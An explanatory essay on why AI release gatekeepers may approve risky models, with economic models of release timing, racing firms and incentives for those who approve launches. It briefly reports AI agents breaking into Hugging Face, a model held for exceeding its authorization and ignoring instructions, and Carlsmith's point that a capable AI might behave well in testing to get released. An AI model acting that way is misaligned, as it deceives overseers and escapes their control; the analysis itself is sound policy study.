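# Visible costs of delay and diffuse costs of harm in AI release decisions

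## What is decided at a release gate and who bears the costs

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, release new ones several times a year, and each needs approval first. The release gate is the point at which a company decides to release a model, hold it, or release it with limits. The gatekeeper is the person or committee with the power to approve or hold it. If the company waits, it loses sales, customers and perhaps its lead over rivals, and people who would have used the model go without something useful. If it releases the model, it may help criminals, mislead users or put into use a system that its makers cannot control. Gatekeepers can usually use a forecast to estimate much of what would be lost by waiting, but they have to guess how a harmful release would affect people they don't know. The question is whether that difference makes them more likely to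 approve a release, and if so, how and by how much.

### Who decides, and with what in hand

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one such gate. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Before a launch, staff test what the model can do in biology and chemistry, in cyberattacks and in speeding up AI research, and record the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out how it could cause severe harm, which safeguards protect against that and how much risk remains. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them too weak and propose other conditions.

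The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. This means the chief executive weighs the safety reports while also being responsible for revenue. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, so the group cannot stall a decision. The board can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's 2025 update for the Paris AI summit. Anthropic requires additional approval when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already create. In that case, the board and a separate body of trustees must both approve, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance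 research centre GovAI.

The choice is wider than yes or no:

- General release makes the model available to the public or to all paying customers.
- A hold keeps it back. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, in the words of its head of safety systems in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization.
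- Limited access gives the model to users the company has vetted and widens the circle later.
- Release with stronger safeguards adds filters, monitoring or refusals, the course that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out for the first model the company rated "Critical" for cyberattack.

Other gates come before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff and systems) and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that companies should have structured safety documentation even earlier, before they continue a frontier training run.

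The gatekeeper considers test results, but OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do. OpenAI's advisory group also takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. Under a competitor clause, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, under conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. The framework doesn't list the launch date among the things the group should weigh, though the group undertakes to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The date can still affect the testing itself. The Decoder, a news site, noted when the framework came out that it followed reports of much shorter safety reviews at OpenAI.

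### The two costs side by side

Delay cost is the revenue, customers, lead over rivals and benefits to users lost by releasing later. Harm cost is the damage a release could cause to anyone, weighted by its probability. Much of this harm may be diffuse, meaning it is spread over so many people, places or years that any single loss is hard to trace to the release.

In a hypothetical example, a company plans to release an office assistant on 1 March. After finding that the model writes very persuasive scam messages, the company's safety team asks for six more weeks to build safeguards.

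| | Holding for six weeks | Releasing on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Near certain | 1 in 50 that a wave of fraud follows; 1 in 200 with the new safeguards |
| Timing | This quarter | Over the next three years |
| Size | $120 million in lost profit, on the sales team's forecast | $10 billion if the fraud comes, though the guess could be wrong by a factor of ten |
| Traceability | Everyone in the company knows who moved the date | Criminals use several firms' models, and most victims never learn which |
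| Who pays | The company, and users who wait | 20 million strangers, at about $500 each; the company pays perhaps a tenth |

The harm cost of releasing on 1 March is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million. With the safeguards it is $50 million, so waiting six weeks for them avoids $150 million in harm. But the company pays only a tenth of any damage, called its borne share, through lawsuits, fines, lost custom or reputation. Waiting would therefore lose the company $120 million and save it only $15 million, so it releases on 1 March.

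For society the sum comes out differently. Suppose $90 million of the missing profit goes to a rival that serves the same customers in the meantime. This is business stealing, a loss to the company but mostly not to anybody else. The remaining $30 million is a real loss, and users go without benefits worth, say, another $50 million. Waiting costs society $80 million and saves it $150 million. (A fuller model would let the date vary and look for the week at which further delay stops paying for itself.)

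Real companies do get figures for the burden of caution. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also reported slower training cycles. Companies sometimes face consequences for harm too. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, counted 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". The best known, a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, had a named victim and a known culprit, both of which a wave of fraud would lack.

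### The argument, and the main objection to it

The case for a tilt toward release runs as follows.

1. For the gatekeeper, the cost of holding a model is probable, near, countable and easy to trace to the decision, and much of it falls on the company.
2. The harm cost of releasing is, for any one model, improbable, late, hard to size and hard to trace, and most of it falls on people outside.
3. Gatekeepers give costs of the second kind less weight than their expected size deserves.
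4. Law, reputation, conscience and fear do not make up the whole of the missing weight.
5. Therefore gatekeepers will release some models that they would hold, or limit, if they counted every cost to everyone at its expected size.

The conclusion applies only to releases where the decision is close. It does not imply that most releases are mistakes, or that anyone involved in the decisions is indifferent to harm.

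The main objection is to the first premise. Holding a model back also has diffuse victims, the users who go without its benefits. A shop owner who would have caught an accounting error, or a patient whose doctor would have spotted a rare disease, never learns that a model was delayed for six weeks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) suggests in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that by the time self-driving cars are common, they may be too safe relative to the human drivers they could have replaced earlier. Nobody could name the people an earlier switch would have saved. Other critics of an AI slowdown, cited by CBS News, argue that restrictions could let China overtake the United States.

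This objection is serious and can reverse the answer in the invented launch. If users missed $150 million in benefits instead of $50 million, waiting would cost society $180 million, more than it saves. The company should then release on 1 March, and a bias toward release would do no damage. But no one deciding at the gate would have a reliable figure for those benefits.

However, the company already counts part of what users lose from a delay, because those who would have paid for the model appear in its sales forecast, while fraud victims appear in no forecast. Forecast revenue is a rough proxy for users' losses, since it leaves out people who would gain without paying and includes sales that a rival would have made anyway. The first premise therefore holds only in part. The company's own share of the delay cost is easy to see, but the users' share is about as hard to see as the harm.

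### Carlsmith on why people deploy risky systems

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, about a more extreme danger than fraud: capable AI systems that would seek power in ways their makers did not intend. He defines deployment as the point at which a system leaves the laboratory or test environment and gains influence in the real world. He asks why anyone would deploy such a system, and takes seriously the doubt that anyone would. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay up, he observes, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to keep dying in crashes.

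His answer starts from a deliberately simple model of the decision. Deciders have some belief about how likely the system is to be dangerous. They add up the benefits and costs of deploying it, both if it is dangerous and if it is not, and compare the result with alternatives such as more tests, retraining or scrapping the project. He lists several reasons to deploy, including profit, power, prestige, solving social problems, the thrill of discovery, the need to keep up with a competitor and the wish to get there first. The reasons against include poor sales of an unreliable product, legal and reputational costs, fear for oneself and one's family, and concern for others.

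A dangerous system can still bring several of the benefits of release. A model that will cause trouble in three years can earn money this year, and its owners may expect the trouble to be small or containable. So people can release a system they know is risky without being foolish or malicious. Carlsmith adds that some people would knowingly accept a modest risk to their own lives for a large enough prize, as people have done for glory or military victory.

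In his account, four things make the problem worse. First, the company deciding on a release does not bear society's losses, as with carbon emissions, and competition adds to this because a company that cuts its testing to stay ahead gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. He sees a difference from climate change, because a large enough AI disaster would also hit the people who caused it. Yet a single release may raise that risk only slightly, and small risks accumulate over many releases. Second, the more companies are able to build such systems, the more likely it is that one of them is overconfident or reckless. Third, useless or plainly misbehaving systems are dropped before the gate, so the systems that reach it are already known to be useful, while any faults they have lie in situations that the tests did not cover. Fourth, a sufficiently capable system with aims of its own would have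 a reason to behave well during testing in order to be released.

Testing demonstrates benefits better than it rules out rare harms. This implies that the release process itself is partly responsible for the imbalance in evidence between the visible costs of delay and the hidden costs of harm.

Carlsmith also gives the best reason to doubt premise 4. He notes that drug companies compete hard and gain from being first without an evident race to the bottom on safety, possibly because markets, regulation and liability have raised the minimum standard. Failures can also be very costly for the firm. He cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But a crash has a known date, place and manufacturer, so the Boeing case shows that a company can pay heavily for harm that others can trace, not whether it would pay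 for diffuse harm.

His account analyzes motives and contains no data on how companies have decided. For simplicity, it also treats the deciders as a single decision-maker, which rules out any conflict between the interests of the company and those of the executive who signs.

### Three claims that people run together

Premise 3 can be true for three reasons. Each requires different evidence, but people often present an argument for one as if it supported all three.

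**The harm falls on others.** Economists call such a cost an externality. The company in the example makes no error in weighing $120 million against $15 million, and its gatekeeper may be calm, well informed and loyal. Evidence for this claim would be that companies bore a small share of the damage in past cases, and that they test longer or release more narrowly where the law makes them pay more of it. Most of Carlsmith's argument falls under this claim.

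**The gatekeeper is judged on delay.** Suppose the law now makes the company pay for all the fraud. Waiting saves it $150 million and costs $120 million, so its owners should want the hold. But the executive who delays the release still has to explain a missed quarter. Any fraud would come later, perhaps under a successor, and in 49 cases out of 50 there would have been none even without the delay, so the caution looks like timidity. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, a news report on the company's planned share listing, predicts similar pressure if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, because analysts could call Anthropic slow even where it believed it had made the right call. This is a journalist's forecast, and better evidence would be records of pay, promotion and blame after late launches and after harmful ones, or release decisions that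 change when a company changes how it judges its gatekeepers while its own costs stay the same. Such records could also show the opposite, since in some jobs the blame falls mainly on whoever approved.

**People give vague harms too little weight.** This could happen even if the gatekeeper owned the whole company, paid for all the damage and answered to no one. She knows both figures but still releases, because a forecast of lost sales feels like a fact and a 1-in-50 chance of something shapeless feels like nothing. This is a bias in the strict sense, a mistake by her own standards. Carlsmith suggests something similar when he writes that some people may give "science-fictiony" risks lower priority when pandemics are raging and billions of dollars are at stake, but he doesn't test it. A test would give one person both losses to bear, equal in expectation, and check whether her choice changes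 when the experimenter makes one loss vaguer, later or more widely spread.

The three causes are hard to tell apart from launch records alone, because each produces the same early release. They can also work against each other. A gatekeeper who hears a vivid story of catastrophe can fear it more than its probability warrants, and that bias would offset some of the harm that the company does not bear.

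## Economic models of firms that compete on release dates

In the office-assistant example, the company could release only on 1 March or six weeks later. A real gatekeeper can choose any date, and each further week of testing usually finds less than the week before. A simple economic model that allows any date shows how the company's best date can differ from society's.

### One company choosing a date

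Suppose the company tests its AI system for T weeks before release. With no testing, the chance of a disaster is p0. Testing removes the remaining risk at a rate k, so after T weeks the chance has fallen to p0·exp(−kT). The disaster would do harm of size H, and each week of waiting costs the company c. The company bears a share s of the harm, and its gatekeeper gives that share a mental weight w. At w = 1 she counts a dollar of expected harm as a dollar, and at w = 0.5 as fifty cents. The total she tries to keep low is

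c·T + w·s·H·p0·exp(−kT)

One more week adds c to the first term and takes about w·s·k·H·p0·exp(−kT) off the second. She should keep testing while the saving exceeds the cost, and stop when the two are equal. That happens at

T* = (1/k) · ln(w·s·k·H·p0 / c)

If the logarithm is negative, even the first week costs more than it saves, so T* = 0 and she releases at once.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p0 is 2%, k is 0.1 a week, H is $100 billion and c is $100 million a week. Expected harm without testing is then $2 billion, and testing at first reduces it by $200 million a week.

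| Who chooses the date | First saving from testing, per week | Cost of waiting, per week | Weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that bears 5% of the harm | $10 million | $100 million | 0 |
| A company that bears all of it | $200 million | $100 million | 6.9 |
| The same company, with a gatekeeper who gives harm half its weight | $100 million | $100 million | 0 |
| Society | $200 million | $50 million | 13.9 |

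Each week of waiting costs the company $100 million and society $50 million. Society loses less because $70 million of the company's loss goes to rivals through business stealing. Society loses the other $30 million, plus $20 million in benefits that users would have received without paying for them.

In this model, a company that pays for all the harm still releases seven weeks too early, because it also counts the sales it would lose to rivals by waiting. Making companies pay for harm would therefore delay releases, but not by enough.

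Only the product of s and w matters in the formula, so a company that bears half the harm and gives it full weight behaves like one that bears all of it and gives it half weight. A gatekeeper whose bosses blame her for lateness adds a private cost to c, which also favors earlier release. With these numbers, the company releases at once whenever w·s is at or below one half, so a law that raised its share of the harm from 5% to 40% would not change the release date.

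Releasing at once costs society $2 billion in expected harm. Waiting 6.9 weeks lowers the total cost of harm and delay to about $1.35 billion, and waiting 13.9 weeks lowers it to about $1.19 billion. The first half of the wait therefore achieves about four-fifths of the savings, and society loses little if the gatekeeper misses the best date by a week or two.

Large user benefits reverse the result, as they did with the office assistant. Suppose users would miss $170 million a week instead of $20 million, perhaps because the system helps doctors find diseases early. Waiting then costs society $200 million a week, as much as testing saves at the start, so the right date is today. The company that bears all the harm still waits 6.9 weeks, which is too long. In general, the company picks society's date when w·s equals its own weekly cost of waiting divided by society's. That means paying for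 twice the harm it causes in the first case and half in the second. A borne share below one therefore doesn't prove that a company releases too early.

### How a rival raises the cost of waiting

The model above treats c as a fixed number, but what a company loses by waiting depends on when its rivals release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models this for general-purpose AI. It begins with a single company and two periods. The company's product is either safe, earning it a profit each period and benefiting consumers, or unsafe, causing a disaster for which the company pays part of the damage. The company can release in the first period and learn whether the product is safe, or run internal tests first and release in the second. The tests never flag a safe product as unsafe but sometimes miss an unsafe one.

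The best release date for the company is also the best for society when the company's liability equals the damage divided by 1 + C, where C is the consumers' benefit as a multiple of the company's profit. If consumers gain as much as the company does, it should pay for half the damage. As with the doctors, a company that collects only half the benefit of releasing would be too cautious if it paid for all the damage.

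A second company changes this. If both release in the same period, they split the market, but a company that releases first keeps more than half after the other arrives. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to user data that improves the product, the company's use of its own models to build the next ones, and the trouble customers have in switching. They look at cases where an early release loses money on average, so two companies acting together might wait. They call it a race to the bottom when both release early even though their joint profits would be highest if neither did.

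The result depends on how the gain from being first compares with the loss from releasing early. In a hypothetical example, one unit of money is one period's profit from a safe product. Each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, an unsafe product costs its maker one unit, and both periods count equally. Tests are perfect, and the two products share the same flaws, so both are safe or both are unsafe. Releasing early loses an average of 0.10 units (0.45 in expected profit minus 0.55 in expected liability).

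- If the first mover keeps 80% of the market, going first gains 0.135 units. This exceeds the loss, so each company releases early whatever it expects the other to do.
- At 70% the gain is 0.09. A company that expects its rival to wait will wait too. If it expects the rival to release, it releases as well, because two companies that share the market also share the loss, which brings each company's part down to 0.05.
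- At 60% the gain is 0.045, and both wait.

Choi and colleagues describe the middle case as driven by fear of missing out. Both companies would earn more by waiting, but each releases only because it expects the other to. Here business stealing causes the race. The first mover takes its extra share from its rival, so that share doesn't change their joint profit.

Competition can also delay release. When internal tests are poor and products are likely to share flaws, each company would like the other to go first and discover whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues find that both may then hold back even though they would jointly earn more by releasing. If liability equals one period's profit and both periods count equally, the chance of an unsafe product must be below two-thirds for companies to release early regardless of what they expect their rivals to do. At higher risks, up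 to about 73%, companies may still race to release for fear of missing out. Above that, neither company releases early, with or without competition.

The model fits a sudden accident better than diffuse harm. It assumes that one period on the market reveals whether a product is safe, and that its maker can then withdraw it and prevent further damage. A company whose assistant writes scam messages may learn nothing from the first year, because victims don't know which product the criminals used. The company would then keep selling the assistant, and its rival would have no failure to learn from.

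Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, an incomplete preprint that has not been peer reviewed, separates the effect of rivalry from the effect of harm that companies don't pay for. In the model, quality rises with development time, and harm falls as quality rises. The first of two companies to release takes a larger share of the market, set at 70% in the worked example. A company without rivals would release at time 2.40 in the model's units, and society would choose 2.64. Two rivals release at 0.38, the earliest time at which releasing first is as profitable as releasing second, when the product has reached about a third of its possible quality. Rivalry therefore accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the rivals' release date and the one society would choose. A tax equal to the harm delays release only to 0.78, because each company still fears that the other will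 release first. These proportions depend on numbers that Qi chose for illustration, but in this model, as in the simple one, paying for harm does not stop companies from competing for each other's customers.

### More firms, and a disaster that hits them all

Other models treat the release decision as part of a race to build a powerful AI system. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, several teams compete to build the first such system, and each can finish sooner by skimping on safety. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them makes disaster more likely, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

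*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes a catastrophe more likely when it arrives. If the number of firms is above a critical level, they expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but they still race.

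Wioletta Dziuda explains why in the University of Chicago policy school's account of the paper (UChicago Harris 2026). Other firms are racing, and a catastrophe would hurt a firm just as much if it stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The borne share alone therefore can't show whether a company has reason to wait. Its owners might expect to bear the full harm of a disaster and still see no reason to wait, if a rival would cause the same disaster anyway. The T* formula should include only the harm that the company's own waiting prevents.

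*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case of this. If both sides would suffer the same harm from a disaster whichever releases first, that harm cancels out when each compares leading with following, so even an enormous harm doesn't affect the release date. This holds only if the danger is equally great whoever leads. If the more careful side would release a safer system, its leading lowers the expected harm, and the harm affects the decision again. The paper also considers sides that regard coming second as infinitely bad. That assumption guarantees the conclusion, because no finite harm could then outweigh delay.

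The results on the number of firms also depend on assumptions. Qi also finds that more competitors lead to earlier release, but in that model the leader keeps the same share however many rivals follow, while the followers split the rest. This assumption makes being late worse with each added competitor. If new competitors also took customers from the leader, releasing first would be worth less.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always speed up AGI, but lower the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical number and raise it when the number is above. When few firms compete, they may spend part of the extra money on safety.

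### Whether firms can agree to wait

Companies in a race would often all gain by slowing down, so they have a reason to agree to do it. Whether they can agree depends partly on what they know about each other, and the effect of this knowledge differs between models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that more information makes disaster more likely, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety that a team that doesn't know its rivals' progress may lack.

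The opposite can hold when firms can adjust their speed over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises steadily. Once the better of the two systems is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Evenly matched firms both pause when they are slightly above the threshold and race when they are far above it. They can still race even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI development.

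*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model of this design by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain because a firm will not keep pausing if its rival could be speeding up in secret. So information about rivals may speed up a one-time race but support restraint among firms that can keep reacting to one another. AI companies release several models a year, which looks more like the second case. Choi and colleagues cite a model by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti in which disclosing private information about a risky project can ease a race or worsen it.

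Promises to delay a release help only if rivals believe them. In Qi's model, companies ignore announced release dates that they can break without penalty. Binding commitments can move release from 0.38 to 2.40, the date that a company without rivals would choose. These commitments are hardest to sustain where the first mover gains most, which is also where the race does the most damage. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. This also suggests why company leaders might ask for regulation while they race, because a rule that binds every company removes the disadvantage of going slowly.

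Rivals could also make a deal in which the one that is behind gives up one dangerous line of work and the leader shares other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such deals between great powers competing over technology, where the benefits of deployment are private and the risks are widely spread. The deal can be self-enforcing, but when the prize for dominance is high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between the two powers.

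### The case against mandatory delays

A government could require every company to wait a fixed time between announcing that a model is finished and releasing it. Qi argues that this would make models worse if companies had to stop development at the announcement and submit a frozen version for review, as drug makers do. Companies would then race to announce. According to Qi, they would announce earlier by exactly the length of the delay, so the release date would stay the same, the model would have had less development, and any delay would leave society worse off than no rule.

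The argument depends on the assumption that development stops, as Qi acknowledges. If companies can keep improving a model during the wait, it comes out later and better. The six weeks in the office-assistant example were for building safeguards, so the argument does not apply to such a hold.

The result does not seem to follow even if development does stop. A fixed delay postpones the leader's and the follower's income by the same time, so it scales both down by the same factor. Qi's own proof divides this factor out, which leaves the original condition for when to move. The companies should therefore announce when they would otherwise have released, and the product would reach the market later by the full delay, with its quality unchanged. Qi instead concludes that they announce earlier.

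With the step corrected, a delay that freezes development makes users wait without improving the product. With Qi's illustrative numbers, society would even gain slightly from the delay, because a product released at 0.38 does more harm than good and the delay postpones that net loss. Companies might still rush to announce for reasons outside the model. For example, if reviewers handled submissions in order and the queue grew, filing early would give a company a larger lead. But the case against waiting periods would then depend on how the regulator runs its queue.

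In either version, a minimum standard has the advantage that a company cannot meet it by filing early. Qi finds that a standard set at the right level produces society's preferred date, if the regulator knows where to set it and can define quality precisely.

### "A rival will release it anyway"

Companies can defend a release by arguing that waiting would prevent no harm. In the simple model, suppose a fraction a of the harm would happen anyway through a rival's product. Testing then prevents only 1 − a of the harm it would otherwise prevent. With the first set of invented numbers, society should wait 13.9 weeks if a is zero. If a is one half, the argument is half true and justifies shortening the wait to 6.9 weeks. Once a reaches three-quarters, society should not wait at all.

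The argument works best for misuse, because criminals who cannot get one model may well use another. It is weaker for harm that comes from a model's own faults, because a second faulty system in hospitals adds its errors to those of the first. The argument is also circular, since the value of a depends on what rivals decide, and they may be reasoning the same way. In the middle case of Choi and colleagues, each company correctly expects the other to release, but both would have waited if each had expected the other to wait.

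Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks who would get an equivalent capability if a system's weights were not published, and how soon. Weights are the numbers that make the system work, and publishing them lets anyone download and run it. Withholding them delays only people who have no other way to get the capability. Sophisticated attackers may steal a similar model, copy one through its public interface or use a foreign release. If such substitutes become available at a rate of λ per year, the chance that an attacker still lacks one after t years is exp(−λt), and release adds to the attacker's capability only in that case.

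In Commey's illustrative baseline, these attackers need 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute, and defenders need 1.43. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still be without one, so release would give defenders somewhat more new capability. Casual criminals have hardly any other way to get the capability, so release gives them almost all of it at once. The wave of fraud in the office-assistant example would come largely from these criminals. The claim that "a rival will release it anyway" may therefore be nearly true for a foreign state but nearly false for a small-time swindler, at least until the rival has released.

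Commey derives a threshold for how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes, above which publishing the weights is better than controlled access. This threshold need not exist. Control is better at any speed if casual misuse is severe enough, or if copies that nobody can recall do enough lasting damage. Publishing can be better even when attackers are slow if the benefits of open access are large.

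The same reasoning applies to a limited release that gives defenders a head start. It succeeds only if defenders deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before general release. Suppose defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and attackers take three months on average to find a substitute. A one-year head start would then succeed 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would do hardly better. A gatekeeper who counts such a release as a safeguard needs to know how fast defenders deploy protection.

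In Commey's economic model, the laboratory weighs its profit against its own share of the harm, as the company does in the T* formula, and it can be too restrictive or too open with its model weights. A laboratory that sells subscriptions to controlled access may withhold weights even when releasing them would do more good than harm, while one that wants its model to become the industry standard may release them too freely because the misuse harms other people.

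Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and controlled access came out best in 18% of them. The share was 8% when the assumptions varied over narrower ranges and 32% when they varied over wider ones. These shares reflect the choice of ranges and are not probabilities. There is also little evidence on substitutes. Commey reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models match the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But the age gap between two models is not a reliable measure of how long a particular attacker needs to find and use a substitute.

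### The missing numbers

None of these three release models supplies real values for s, k or H. Choi and colleagues set liability at one period's profit in their general case to see how the other quantities interact. Qi picks numbers for illustration, and Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the time attackers need to obtain a substitute and the harm done by people who could cause it only with a public release. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the racing effect, but only for the speed of development and within its own model of rapid AI progress.

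Some of these gaps matter more than others. In the simple model, if H is ten times larger, society waits 23 weeks longer. An error in s may change nothing, or, if it moves s past the point where testing becomes worthwhile for the company, it may change the predicted choice from immediate release to a wait of several weeks. Settlements and company accounts could put rough limits on s, and experiments could do the same for w.

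The testing rate k is the most unusual of the three, because either a high or a low value can justify a short wait. For a company that bears all the harm in the first example, testing at a rate of 0.05 a week is too slow to justify any delay. At 0.1 the company waits 6.9 weeks, but at 0.5 it waits only 4.6, because by then testing has found most of the serious faults. Companies could estimate k from their own records of how many serious faults each extra week of testing found.

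## How the people who approve releases are judged

The person who approves a release can have different interests from her company. She answers to a chief executive, a board or investors, who judge her mostly on what they later see.

### What others see afterwards

| | The model is harmful | The model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | Damage, perhaps years later. Critics blame the gatekeeper if someone traces it to the model and to her. | Sales and satisfied users. The product team gets most of the credit, and nobody complains about the gatekeeper. |
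| **Hold** | A late launch and no disaster. Colleagues blame her for the delay, and few people credit her for harm that never happened. | A late launch and no disaster. Colleagues blame her for the delay. |

When an approver delays a release, her bosses can see what the delay cost but not whether it prevented harm, because the launch slips and nothing bad follows whether the model was harmful or safe. If she approves the release and the harm is diffuse, they also can't tell the two cases apart for a while, because a harmful model sells as well as a safe one.

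Elections offer some evidence on how people who correctly hold back a release are judged. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared natural disasters, government spending and election returns in the United States. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparation prevents about $15 of later damage.

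*Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, from the 2035 Initiative, summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) that found more support for preparedness spending than earlier work had suggested. Legislators typically assume that the public prefers relief. If they are wrong, they may neglect prevention in the mistaken belief that voters won't thank them for it. Someone who approves AI releases could misjudge her board in the same way.

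A gatekeeper's bosses also know more than voters do, since they can read the test results behind a hold. Sometimes outsiders learn the reason too. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reported that the company had found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. A gatekeeper can defend a hold more easily when she can point to a fault like this than when she suspects a danger that no test has yet shown.

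### What a gatekeeper learns from her own record

Suppose a company builds 20 models, one of which is harmful, and nobody can tell in advance which. One gatekeeper holds all 20 until the company has added safeguards that would prevent the harm. She sees the costs of 20 delays but not the harm she prevented. Another gatekeeper releases each model without delay, and 19 of them cause no harm. After ten releases, there is an even chance that she has seen no harm.

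Neither record shows which policy was better, because that depends on the size of the losses. If each hold costs $10 million, holding all 20 models costs $200 million. That is cheaper than releasing them all if the harmful model would do $1 billion of damage, but more expensive if it would do only $100 million. In either case, 19 of the second gatekeeper's 20 releases go well.

Her bosses face the same difficulty when they decide whom to promote. Suppose instead that every model has a separate 5% chance of being harmful. About 36% of gatekeepers who approve everything would make 20 releases with no harmful ones. If investigators trace only half of the harmful releases, about 60% would have clean records. A company that promotes people for fast launches and clean records would promote many who had never blocked a release.

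A third gatekeeper reviews 20 models and holds only the harmful one. Her record shows 19 punctual launches and one late one, the same as that of a colleague who held one safe model by mistake. The company could tell them apart by continuing to test held models and recording the faults it finds. A rival's release of a similar model can also help if it causes a visible disaster, because the hold then looks wise. But if the rival's model causes fraud that nobody traces, the hold looks timid even though it was right.

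### Rewards for speed

Bosses may want both speed and safety, but they can measure a launch date much more easily than they can measure care. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) shows what can go wrong when one person has two tasks and the employer can measure only one of them. In its example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes remodelling on time, but can't measure his attention to detail.

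1. The builder divides his time between speed and detail. An hour on either costs him the same effort, and he is willing to work a certain number of hours, say 40 a week, without a bonus.
2. The owner values both, but the job is worth nothing to her if he gives no attention to detail.
3. If she pays a flat fee, he works 40 hours and is happy to divide them as she asks.
4. If she adds a bonus for speed, an hour on speed earns him extra money and an hour on detail earns nothing. He therefore spends all his time on speed, and the job is worthless to her.
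5. If she penalises speed, he spends no time on it. The flat fee is therefore best, even if he doesn't mind risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this argument to explain why home-remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so rewarding speed does less harm to the quality of the work. By the same reasoning, an AI company that measured safety well could reward fast launches with less risk to safety.

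Builders in the example switch completely to speed because an hour on one task replaces an hour on the other. A more general version of the model allows partial competition between the tasks. If the employer can measure speed exactly but cannot measure safety at all, and the worker still puts some effort into both, the best reward for speed is

reward for speed = value of speed − (value of safety × safety effort displaced)

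The first two terms are what one more hour of each kind of effort is worth to the company. The last is the number of hours of safety work the worker drops for each extra hour spent on speed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra hour spent on speed is worth $100 to the company and an extra hour spent on safety is worth $150. If an hour on speed displaces half an hour of safety work, the best reward for that hour is $25. If it displaces four-fifths of an hour, the formula gives minus $20, so the company should penalise speed slightly, or offer no reward if staff could avoid the penalty by slowing down.

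The argument therefore works only if speed and safety compete for the staff's effort. Sometimes work on one helps the other. Engineers who automate their tests may launch faster and also find it easier to look for faults. If an hour on speed adds 12 minutes of safety work, the best reward rises to $130, more than the speed itself is worth. Whether the tasks help each other depends on how work on one changes the staff's effort on the other, because the company can benefit from both even when they compete.

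One remedy for competing tasks is to weaken the reward for the task the company can measure. Another is to separate the jobs, with strong rewards for people whose work is easy to measure and flat pay for the rest. Companies can also replace rewards with rules, such as a fixed minimum testing period. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies partly as a response to work that is hard to measure. They add that speed and care can't always be separated. One team can sell the model and another can test it, but somebody still has to weigh the launch date against the test results.

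Meta is a partial example of giving the same people a measured task and an unmeasured one instead of separating the two. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* reports that Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch products, among other measures. Under a plan reported in 2025, those teams would also decide whether many of their products needed a manual risk review, which had previously been the default. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

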